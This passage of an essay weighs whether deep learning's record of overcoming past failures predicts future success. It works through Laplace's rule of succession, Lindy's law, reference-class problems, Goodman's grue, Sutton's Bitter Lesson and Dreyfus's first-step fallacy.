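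| Block-stacking plans (Blocksworld) | 2023 | 97.8% in 2024; much lower on long or disguised puzzles | Reinforcement learning and chain of thought |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness | Newer models and better handling of their history |
| Small hostile changes to inputs | 2013 | Persists; new attacks have beaten tested defences | Training against known attacks helps in part |
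| Fabricated facts | 2020 | Persists; 26% wrong on hard questions for one 2025 model, against 75% for an older one | Training to decline when unsure |
| Hostile instructions in documents | 2022 | Persists; about 1% of attacks succeeded in one 2025 browser test | Safety training and filters |
| Inventing research methods | 2026 | Weak; at best 15% of a human method's gain | Too early to say |

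## How much does a run of successes say about the next case?

The track-record argument infers from the failures deep learning has overcome that it will overcome the ones that remain. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what could justify any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. He thought every such inference relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains Hume's argument that no reasoning can support this principle. Logic alone can't prove it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience can't support it either, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Philosophers have never agreed on an answer. Hume's problem doesn't count especially against optimism about deep learning, since it applies just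 as much to the expectation that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing. But it means that a run of successes supports no prediction without an assumption about how the next case relates to the earlier ones. Probability theory lets people state that assumption exactly and work out what follows.

### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose that critics have pointed to 20 failures and deep learning has overcome every one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a run like this implies for the next case, on three assumptions:

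1. Deep learning has the same chance, p, of overcoming each failure.
2. Given p, the outcomes are independent, so success in one case makes success in another no more or less likely.
3. Nobody knows p, and before any results come in, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. The prior here is uniform, which means it treats all values as equally likely.

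Picture p as a point that lands at random on a line running from 0 to 1. Each attempt to overcome a failure is another random point on the same line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of p. (If p is 0.7, seven-tenths of the line lies to its left, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7.) A run of 20 successes means that p lies to the right of all 20 other points. There are 21 points altogether, and each is equally likely to be the one furthest right. So before any results come in, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 1/21, and by the same reasoning the chance of 21 in a row is 1/22. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of another success after the first 20:

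(1/22) ÷ (1/21) = 21/22, or about 95 per cent

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After n successes in n attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, uses the same kind of division for longer runs. The next k attempts all succeed with probability:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

After 20 successes, then, the probability that deep learning overcomes all of the next 20 failures is 21/41, or 51 per cent, and the probability that it overcomes all of the next 100 is 21/121, or 17 per cent. The probability of overcoming them all tends to zero as the number of future failures grows without limit.

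An optimist who reasons this way can be 95 per cent sure that deep learning will overcome its next failure and should still think it unlikely to overcome all of the next 100. If p were known to be exactly 21/22, the chance of overcoming all 100 would be below 1 per cent. Laplace's rule gives a higher figure because each further success would raise the estimate of p.

The number of remaining obstacles therefore matters a great deal. Cremer's interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning. On Laplace's assumptions, if those were the next 40 cases after 20 successes, the chance of overcoming them all would be 21/61, or 34 per cent. The no-barrier claim does not require overcoming all of them, but 20 successes give little assurance to anyone who thinks that human-level ability depends on overcoming a long list of separate obstacles.

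The real record is mixed. After r successes in m attempts, the rule gives a chance of (r + 1)/(m + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Someone who counted eight failures as overcome and four as lasting would put the chance at 9/14, or 64 per cent. Counting the four as lasting is harsh, because researchers may yet overcome them, but leaving them out would make the estimate too high.

In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad asked whether the vanishing probability was a quirk of infinite series. He imagined drawing balls from an urn containing a finite number of balls, without putting any back, and got the same formulas. If there are 120 failures in all and deep learning has overcome 20, the chance that it will overcome all the rest is 21/121. Zabell reports that people saw this as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability. By this reasoning, even "all ravens are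 black" would remain doubtful until somebody had looked at most of the world's ravens.

### Giving "always" a chance

The difficulty comes from the uniform prior, which spreads the probability over infinitely many values of p. The single value 1, at which deep learning always succeeds, therefore starts with a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) describes how Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded to Broad by giving a general law some probability of its own at the start. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), the biologist Haldane was the first to turn this idea into a specific formula, in 1932, and Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule a year later.

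In the simplest version, half of the prior goes to "always succeeds" and the other half to Laplace's uniform spread. If deep learning always succeeds, 20 successes in a row were certain. On the uniform spread they had a chance of 1/21. The evidence is therefore 21 times as probable under "always", and even odds become odds of 21 to 1. That makes the probability of "always" 21/22. Laplace's rule gave the same number for the next failure alone, and here it covers every future failure. (Jeffreys divided his prior into thirds, for "always", "never" and anything in between. The first success eliminates "never", and the other two started at even odds, so after 20 successes the answer is the same.)

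Few people would give "always" a starting probability of exactly zero or one half, so the table adds someone who starts at 1 per cent. All three have seen the same 20 successes.

| Starting probability of "always" | Next failure overcome | Next 20 all overcome | Next 100 all overcome | Every future one overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 95.5% | 51.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 1% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 31.8% | 17.5% |
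| 50% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 95.5% |

After twenty successes, the three people nearly agree, despite their different priors, that deep learning will probably overcome its next failure. They still disagree completely about whether it will ever encounter one it can't overcome.

The 95.5 per cent in the bottom right corner is also high in large part because "always" is compared with a weak alternative. Laplace's uniform spread includes success rates such as 0.1 and 0.3, which 20 straight successes all but rule out and which no serious pessimist would defend. If the pessimist instead holds that deep learning overcomes 95 per cent of failures and gets permanently stuck on the other 5 per cent, a run of 20 successes has a probability of 36 per cent, so the evidence favours "always" by less than three to one. Starting from even odds, the probability of "always" then rises only to 74 per cent.

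It is sometimes reasonable to give a universal law a prior probability of one half. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had checked it up to four billion billion without finding an exception, and arithmetic has many laws without exceptions. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan made a similar point in 1847. He accepted that Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 cases all matching the first 100, but called this "at variance with all our notions" and explained that people usually approach a new case with a strong belief in uniform laws. An optimist about deep learning needs a comparable reason to expect a law, beyond the successes themselves, such as an argument that networks can learn anything a brain can.

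### How long will the progress last?

People often state the track record in years instead of counting failures. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued for a version of this rule by assuming that we are not observing the thing at a special moment in its lifetime.

Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far. If the present is not a special moment, the share of the trend's whole life that has already gone by is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend will end within t more years only if its whole life is shorter than a + t, which means that the share gone by is more than a/(a + t). The chance of that is:

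1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

When t equals a, the answer is one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting as long again.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander recalled several forecasts of plateaus that came too early, then applied the rule to AI. He dated the era of scaling from 2019, seven years earlier, and so put the chance that the trend would end within another two years at 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. He illustrated the rule with a traveller who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. An eruption within the next hour seems likely, and the formula puts the chance at 60/70, or 86 per cent. If the sign said 100,000 years, an eruption within the next hour would seem extremely unlikely.

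Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer for AI if each year of continued progress counts as a success. After seven successes, the probability that the next two years are also successes is 8/10, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that the trend ends. Counting in months gives 22.0 per cent. This dependence on the unit is awkward, and *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how far apart the results can be. After a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if a trial lasts a decade and 11/21 if it lasts a year. Sevilla and Erdil recommend making the intervals shorter and shorter until the answer converges. For a run without interruptions, it converges to the formula that Gott had derived in a different way.

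Alexander wrote that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, so the trend has an even chance of lasting longer. The mean is infinite because very long futures are not rare enough for the average to converge. The formula gives a 10 per cent chance that the trend lasts at least another 63 years and a 1 per cent chance that it lasts at least another 693. If every future longer than 100 years is counted as exactly 100, the mean is 19 years. With a cut-off of 1,000 years it is 35, and each further factor of ten adds about 16.

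Some versions of Lindy's law are about the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines the law as a mean remaining life proportional to age, which requires long lives to be rarer than in Gott's version. If a seven-year-old trend has a mean remaining life of seven years, the chance that it ends within two years is 40 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in Gott's version, and its median remaining life is just under three years. So two people could both cite Lindy's law for AI and differ by almost a factor of two on the chance that a trend ends soon.

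Even Gott's version is less informative than "another seven years" suggests. His usual 95 per cent range for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, which gives the scaling era between about nine weeks and 273 years more. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves objects that such predictions come true too easily. Gott predicted that the musical *Cats*, which had played for 3,885 days, would run for between 100 days and 415 years more, and Caves points out that anyone could have given a similar range without any analysis.

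### When is ignorance the right assumption?

Laplace's most famous example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed him for it, but Zabell defends him by quoting his next sentence, where Laplace says that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates days and seasons. Laplace meant the calculation for a person who knows only that the sun has risen many times. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of his 1814 book, he says that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

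People who apply the rule to modern questions are rarely that ignorant. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper. When it opened, it had stood for zero years, so the rule gave it a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in its first year, though engineers knew the risk was much lower. The essay proposes adding a number to the bottom of the fraction, chosen so that the starting probability is believable. This correction can matter a lot after seven years, though it hardly matters after a very long run.

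It isn't clear which prior represents complete ignorance. Someone who has no idea about p, the chance of overcoming one failure, presumably has no idea about p², the chance of overcoming two in a row. But a uniform prior on p² puts the chance of a first success at 2/3, while Laplace's uniform prior on p puts it at 1/2. The economist John Maynard Keynes mocked the habit of treating ignorance as even odds by asking whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half. The choice between these priors matters little for the track record, because after 20 successes the chance of another is 22/23 on the first and 21/22 on the second. On both priors, though, the probability that deep learning will always overcome its failures is zero, and it stays zero after any number of successes.

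The assumption that the cases are alike is a bigger problem. Laplace's rule requires them to be exchangeable, which means that the order of successes and failures makes no difference to the probabilities. Henderson describes this as a natural way to formalise Hume's principle that the future resembles the past. Pessimists who say that researchers solved the easiest problems first reject this assumption. If they are right, the chance of success falls along the series and 21/22 is too high. Optimists may reject it too, because researchers now have better tools and far more computing power than when the series began. If that makes success more likely, 21/22 is too low. The 20 cases may also be less separate than they look. If they all came from one underlying weakness, they count as one success, and the rule gives a probability of 2/3 for the next.

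Gott's argument has a further gap, which Caves (2008) illustrates with dogs in *Predicting future duration from present age*. In a large group of dogs picked without regard to age, about half are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know the dog's age, we should start with how long dogs usually live, rule out lifespans shorter than 12 years, and keep the rest in their original proportions. Caves shows that this method gives Gott's formula only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which assumes no typical lifespan.

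In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his physics department. Six were over ten, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule implied that he could expect to win $3,000 in total. Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets", and also objected that his rule applied only to a random dog from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

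Unlike dogs, AI progress has no known lifespan, but we are not completely ignorant of how long it might last. It depends on data centres, chips, electricity and investors' money, and people can estimate how fast each of these will grow. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts that a good model of the process is better than Lindy's law, and offers the law only for conditions of "true ignorance". He then argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either produce a model of their own or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law.

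This demand is fair to make of people who expect progress to stop about now simply because it cannot go on for ever. It is less effective against other pessimists, because the law concerns how many years a trend will last and they are usually making a claim about how far the method can go. The trend could continue for seven more years and still stop short of human ability. It could also end within two years because progress speeds up, since Alexander's 22 per cent covers any change in the trend's shape. And the default for black boxes doesn't apply to an argument that derives a ceiling from how networks work, because that argument doesn't treat AI as a black box.

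The calculation also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2010, when the ten-billion-fold growth in computation began, makes the trend 16 years old in 2026 and lowers the chance of an end within two years to 11 per cent. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, raises it to about 55 per cent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests averaging over several plausible starting dates, which is sensible, but someone still has to decide which dates are plausible.

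An optimist who relies on Lindy's law also has to apply it to the lasting failures. Image classifiers have been vulnerable to tiny, deliberate changes to an image since at least 2013. After 13 years, the law gives that weakness an even chance of lasting another 13, and only a 13 per cent chance of disappearing within two.

### Where might a ceiling be?

Counting successes or years leaves out how difficult the tasks were, which both sides care about. A better method compares the hypothesis that there is no ceiling with hypotheses that put a ceiling at particular levels of difficulty.

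Imagine ten levels. A ceiling at level 5 means that deep learning can reach level 5 but never get past it. Someone starts with a probability of 1/2 that there is no ceiling and spreads the other half evenly over the ten levels, which gives each possible ceiling 1/20. When a system passes level 5, the ceilings at levels 1 to 5 are refuted. Those at levels 6 to 10 survive, with a combined weight of 5/20, or 1/4. "No ceiling" had predicted the success with certainty, so it keeps its weight of 1/2. Its new probability is its share of what remains:

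(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Once a system passes level 9, the only possible ceiling left is at level 10, which has a weight of 1/20. The probability of "no ceiling" is then 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The track-record argument is most persuasive in this form. Critics named specific points where deep learning would stop, and the case for a ceiling weakened as deep learning passed them.

Even here, each success makes the next one slightly less likely, while making it more likely that there is no ceiling at all. At the start, the chance of passing level 1 is 19/20. After level 5, the chance of passing level 6 is 14/15, and after level 9, the chance of passing level 10 is 10/11. The chance falls because any ceiling that exists must lie in the levels that remain. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, each success makes the next one more likely.

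Now suppose that any ceiling must lie above level 10. Deep learning would then pass all ten levels under every hypothesis, so seeing it pass them doesn't favour one hypothesis over another, and the probability of "no ceiling" stays at 50 per cent. The next table compares this case with some others.

| Starting probabilities | "No ceiling" after level 5 | After level 9 | After level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
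| No ceiling 50%, ceiling at levels 1–10 50% | 67% | 91% | 100% |
| No ceiling 10%, ceiling at levels 1–10 90% | 18% | 53% | 100% |
| No ceiling 50%, levels 1–10 25%, above level 10 25% | 57% | 65% | 67% |
| No ceiling 50%, ceiling above level 10 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two people began far apart, but the evidence brings them together because they agreed about where a ceiling could be. The last two never converge with them. The disagreement that remains after ten successes comes from how much probability each person gave beforehand to a high ceiling, and they cannot tell from the record of levels 1 to 10 who was right about that.

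Pessimists have disagreed about where deep learning's ceiling is. Anyone who thought in 2020 that language models would never learn to count trophies was wrong. The paper on Deutsch's principle ruled out only one kind of extrapolation, so most of the successes since then are not evidence against it, but they don't support it either, because someone who expects no ceiling also predicted them. After a success, a pessimist can reasonably conclude that the ceiling is higher if they already considered that a serious possibility. If they were certain that the ceiling was at the level deep learning has just passed, a higher ceiling is a new hypothesis that needs its own support.

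That support has to come from outside the run of successes. Henderson similarly says of induction in general that assumptions about the world enter the calculation through the prior. A principled argument for a ceiling bears on the prior because it gives a reason to assign some probability to a ceiling at a certain level, whatever deep learning has done below it. Suppose someone thinks an impossibility argument that puts the ceiling at level 12 has a 40 per cent chance of being sound. They cannot give "no ceiling" more than 60 per cent, even after deep learning has passed the first 11 levels. If a system gets past level 12, the argument was wrong. Optimists can also argue about the prior, by giving reasons to think that a trained network can learn whatever people can.

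## Why can a good track record mislead?

A tally of overcome failures can be accurate and still mislead readers about what comes next, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and published. Suppose that deep learning has 100 weaknesses, of which 40 show up in a single prompt and 60 appear only after weeks of use. Critics publish the 40. Developers read the criticism, and within a few years they fix 38 of the published weaknesses and 12 of the others. The success rate is 95 per cent in the public record but 50 per cent across all 100 weaknesses.

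The failures that Marcus's prompts produced were easy to show, since anyone can see that four plates with one cookie each do not hold 24 cookies. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of work and expert judgment to expose weaknesses in AI research agents. The record at any given moment will contain few failures like these, because they take longer to find.

Publishing a failure can also make a later success weaker evidence of progress, because the published examples may get into the training data, either when a developer adds them or when a program collects them from the web. This contamination lets a model give the right answers without having the ability that the examples were meant to test. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes a subtler problem, shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons.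 By 2021 machines were outscoring people on tests with names such as "reading comprehension", but she considered them far from having the general abilities those names describe. Judging deep learning by the names of the tests therefore overstates what it has mastered.

Optimists have good replies. Fresh test questions guard against contamination, and AI systems have now proved open conjectures, so the training data contained no proofs to copy. Critics also want their examples to last, which gives them a motive to select failures that are unusually hard to repair, and that bias would make the record too gloomy. Because critics and developers have both shaped the list, it is hard to tell which bias is larger. It would be fairer to choose the cases beforehand by a neutral rule, such as including every mistake that a random sample of users reported in one month, and to check them all again years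 later. Cremer's 40 limitations come closer to this than Marcus's prompts do, because she collected them before most of the recent progress.

### Are the remaining problems of the same kind?

Anyone predicting from past successes has to decide which past cases are similar enough to the next one to include, and these form the reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2022 that deep learning researchers make theirs far too broad. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes the field's "central dogma" that a new problem needs only new training examples, because the same kinds of network and training method will work again.

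Narayanan and Kapoor reply that perception, judgment and social prediction are radically different problems. Recognising a cat in a photograph is perception, and the photograph contains all the information needed. Marking an essay is judgment, and good markers can disagree about the right answer. Forecasting whether someone will commit a crime is social prediction, and the outcome may depend on events that haven't happened yet. Twenty successes at perception are therefore weak evidence about social prediction.

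They also distinguish deep learning's past technical barriers from the socio-technical ones it faces now. In the 1980s, researchers had too little data and computing power. But a team of data scientists working on car financing struggled even to define what their model should predict. What a lender should count as a good loan is a question that cannot be answered with more computing power. Products also meet endless unusual situations outside the laboratory. Mistakes in these cases are tolerable for an advertising system, but in medicine or driving a single failure can be catastrophic.

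The essay's statement that deep learning "works well in a limited set of domains and tasks" looks far too modest now that language models write software and prove theorems. The essay also said that people were still waiting for self-driving cars, but by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Most of the forecasts that Mitchell collects gave 2020 as the date, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about the gap between laboratory and road was a good guide to the delay, though it would have been a poor reason to expect permanent failure.

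Their boldest sentence called prediction "the one thing it's really bad at". They later added a note saying that this was oversimplified, and that they had meant that social predictions were inaccurate and deep learning hardly improved on simple statistical formulas. The narrower claim may still be right. A job applicant's file may not contain the information needed to predict how well they will do, but in that case human recruiters face the same limit.

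An optimist can also point to the variety of the successes. Similar networks have learned to label images, transcribe speech, translate, program and play Go, and the essay concedes that deep learning is quite general compared with earlier methods. This variety justifies a wider reference class, but mainly for tasks where someone can define and score success, since most of the successes were of that kind.

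### What is it a record of?

Developers overcame these failures partly by changing their methods. The image generator that won Alexander's bet had a different design from the one that prompted the bet, and the gains in planning and mathematics came in large part from reinforcement learning. A record like this is good evidence that researchers find ways to fix failures, but much weaker evidence that any particular year's method would have been enough.

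The record for the fastest aircraft has a similar history. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, each type of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. Someone in the age of propellers would have been right to expect faster aircraft, but not to expect that propellers would power them. The succession stopped when ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

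A researcher can be optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its current methods. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, left the start-up Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start his own, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. He wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. If he succeeds, some optimists will be tempted to add the result to deep learning's record, even though Sutton set out to rework deep learning thoroughly.

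The optimist's best reply is that the changes so far have kept a deep network trained by gradient descent at the centre. This supports the moderate claim that such networks will remain the main component of whatever comes next. It does not establish how many new ideas the remaining problems require, or how long researchers will take to have them.

### Emeralds, bismuth and wax

Even if the method had never changed, the record would fit more than one generalisation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If these cases justify "all emeralds are green", they seem to justify "all emeralds are grue" just as well, yet the two generalisations imply different colours for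 the first emerald examined after that date.

Deep learning's record has rival descriptions that are harder to dismiss than grue emeralds. One is "deep learning overcomes its failures". Another is "deep learning overcomes failures where a person or a program can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one". Answers could be checked quickly for the trophies, the pictures, the block-stacking plans and the mathematics, so these successes fit both descriptions and we can't use them to choose between the two. But only the first description implies that deep learning will overcome its failures in research judgment, where it may take months to find out whether an idea was any good.

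An optimist may object that a critic can always find some feature that the past successes share and the next case lacks. That is true, and a critic who offers only the date, as in "deep learning overcomes failures that people noticed before 2027", can be ignored. Quick checking is a better candidate because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. We know this from how training works, and counting more successes would not have revealed it.

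Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that whether an induction is justified depends on facts about its subject matter. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. They have the same form, but a chemist will accept the bismuth inference after a few measurements and reject the one about wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures.

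On Norton's theory, the fact about elements licenses the inference, and no universal rule could. A rule such as "generalise only about things that are uniform" is useless until somebody says which things are uniform in which respects, and that takes particular facts about bismuth and wax. Norton's slogan for this is "All induction is local." The licensing fact also shows how risky an inference is. Some elements, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points, so the fact the chemist relies on has exceptions. Someone who wants a safer inference should therefore learn more about the subject rather than look for a better general formula.

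*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects to Norton's theory that the central disputes about induction are over the proper standards and aims of inference, which facts alone cannot settle. Two people might agree on everything known about neural networks and still differ over how much evidence justifies a confident forecast. The objection limits how much Norton's theory can help the debate about deep learning, but most of the disagreement there is still about the facts.

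The limitations on Cremer's list differ in kind, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same methods to overcome them all. Success with some of them may therefore tell us little about the rest. The track-record argument would be much stronger if the limitations were more alike, for example if most of them had a common cause that developers know how to remove, such as too little computation or training data.

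### Does the "Bitter Lesson" supply the missing fact?

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that because the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, methods that can use more computation keep improving, while methods that depend on knowledge built in by people help at first and then level off. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit: search, in which a program works through possible moves or solutions, and learning.

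His evidence comes from four areas. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Programs had similar success in Go 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later took the statistical approach further. In computer vision, networks replaced hand-specified features such as edges.

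Sutton's argument is much better than a bare count of successes, because it gives a reason why they happened and why more should follow. But it shows only that general methods did better than hand-built knowledge in four areas, and the better method may still be unable to solve the remaining problems. To conclude that deep learning will overcome its remaining failures, we must also assume that search and learning will keep scaling on every kind of problem. Sutton supports that assumption with the same four cases, so it is a track-record argument too.

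DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson applies to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that it holds only for narrow tasks with a clear right answer. Language models have weakened this objection a good deal, because they can handle ordinary conversation, which is not a narrow task.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's account of the history in *A Better Lesson*, posted a week after Sutton's essay. He pointed out that image-labelling networks worked so well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. People had also designed the networks' structure and training and assembled huge sets of labelled examples. Brooks argued that human ingenuity had moved into this work and that Sutton had stopped counting it. He also questioned whether the cost of computation would keep falling, because some computer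 architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to 20. Companies have increased the computation behind leading systems anyway by buying far more chips, but this depends on their willingness to pay, which is less reliable than falling costs.

Sutton wrote the optimists' favourite essay, but he doubts that its lesson supports the case for language models. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel told him that people use the essay to justify scaling these models up. Sutton agreed that they exploit massive computation, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton appealed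 to the track record, answering that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake but had always turned out to be one in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into it.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Chess had featured in an argument about AI's prospects long before Sutton used it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained in a report that early progress had raised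 false hopes because researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 collection of papers on AI, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The man is nearer to the moon, but climbing further will never get him there, and he would do better to come down and try something else. This mistake became known as the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell traces to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus (2012) adds in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that calling something a first step already assumes a successful last one.

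The fallacy is real, and Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not lead to good translation. But his own forecast shows how hard it is to tell where an approach will stop making progress. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought digital computers suited to two, simple associations and simple formal systems such as noughts and crosses. He expected little from them in chess and Go, and considered everyday language and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns wholly beyond them. Computers have since mastered both games and made enormous progress with language and images. Dreyfus had correctly identified the limits of one style of programming but attributed them to the digital computer. He even quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a different sort of machine that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", a description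 that fits neural networks rather well, although they run on digital computers.

Optimists can also reply that some first steps do lead to the goal. Pointing out the fallacy shows that we can't infer eventual success from early progress, but it gives no reason to expect failure. To predict that climbing trees will never get anyone to the moon, a critic has to know something about trees and the moon. Likewise, to predict that deep learning will fail, critics would need to know what the remaining tasks require and why trained networks cannot provide it.

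### A graveyard of theories and a cycle of winters

Philosophers of science have analysed track-record reasoning most thoroughly in a debate about whether successful theories are true. Scientific realists think they are at least approximately true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the pessimistic induction as a challenge to this optimism. According to this argument, scientists have abandoned many theories that were once successful, so they will probably abandon today's too. Larry Laudan gave the argument its best-known form in 1981, with a list of discarded theories that included the optical aether, vital forces in physiology and the spontaneous generation of living things.

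Mizrahi (2012), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, argues that the inference is fallacious however one formulates it. Laudan picked his theories to make a case against realism instead of drawing them at random from the history of science, and one of Mizrahi's objections is that generalising from such a "cherry-picked" list commits the fallacy of biased statistics. A list of sceptics' refuted claims about deep learning has the same defect if an optimist compiled it to show that sceptics are always wrong.

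Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, raises another objection to Laudan's list. Science has grown exponentially, so at least 80 per cent of all scientific work is recent, while many of Laudan's examples are old. Fahrbach concludes that the old theories that failed are a poor guide to theories that have survived far more testing. *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* adds that success comes in degrees, and that a theory becomes more successful as more of its predictions fit the observations. But earlier generations could have made the same argument, because science was growing exponentially then too, and they would have been wrong about many of their theories.

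*Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* lists another standard objection, that the induction commits the "turnover fallacy". Imagine ten fields with one accepted theory each. Nine have never changed their theory, and the tenth has replaced its theory 20 times. History then contains 20 discarded theories, but nine of the ten current ones have perfect records. Deep learning's successes could also be concentrated in one area. Twenty overcome failures might all come from written reasoning problems, where progress has been fast, while vulnerability to small hostile changes has hardly decreased.

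All of this applies equally to pessimists who cite the history of AI. Mitchell recounts how optimism in the 1950s and 1960s gave way to a collapse of funding in the 1970s, an "AI winter". A revival in the 1980s, built largely on programs that followed experts' rules, ended in a second winter. When she received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications. In mid-2021 she thought the cycle would probably continue. But two winters are a small sample, and the methods that disappointed investors were mostly not deep learning. Neural networks did disappoint people in the 1980s and 1990s because they would not scale to complex problems, but more data and computing power later overcame that failure. A winter is also a loss of money and enthusiasm, which can happen to a method that is still far from its limits.

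An optimist could add, adapting Fahrbach's argument, that computation has grown so fast that nearly all neural network training has taken place since the last AI winter, and that the earlier disappointments should therefore count for little. This is partly fair, but an enthusiast in 1985 could also have said that computers had improved enormously since the previous winter.

Optimists often cite the critics' record of error. Narayanan and Kapoor think many researchers dismiss doubts about predicting crime or job performance because they have heard for decades that neural networks can't do one thing or another, and have seen the sceptics proved wrong. But one critic's mistake about chess is poor evidence against another's claim about social prediction, and optimists have a long record of error themselves. In 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human job within 20 years. Elon Musk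 promised in 2019 that more than a million fully self-driving Teslas would be on the road a year later. Anyone who discounts pessimists for their past mistakes should also discount optimists for theirs, and then has to examine the arguments.

### Who has to prove what?

Some optimists think they can avoid all these difficulties by putting the burden of proof on the other side. Alexander, for example, asks anyone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level to produce a model or accept Lindy's law. Feigenbaum and Feldman argued similarly in the field's early years, writing in 1963 that no evidence, argument or theorem had ever demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle" between the programs of the day and human intelligence. The computer scientist Paul Armer more carefully allowed that machines might have an upper limit, but saw no evidence that it was close to what they could already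 do.

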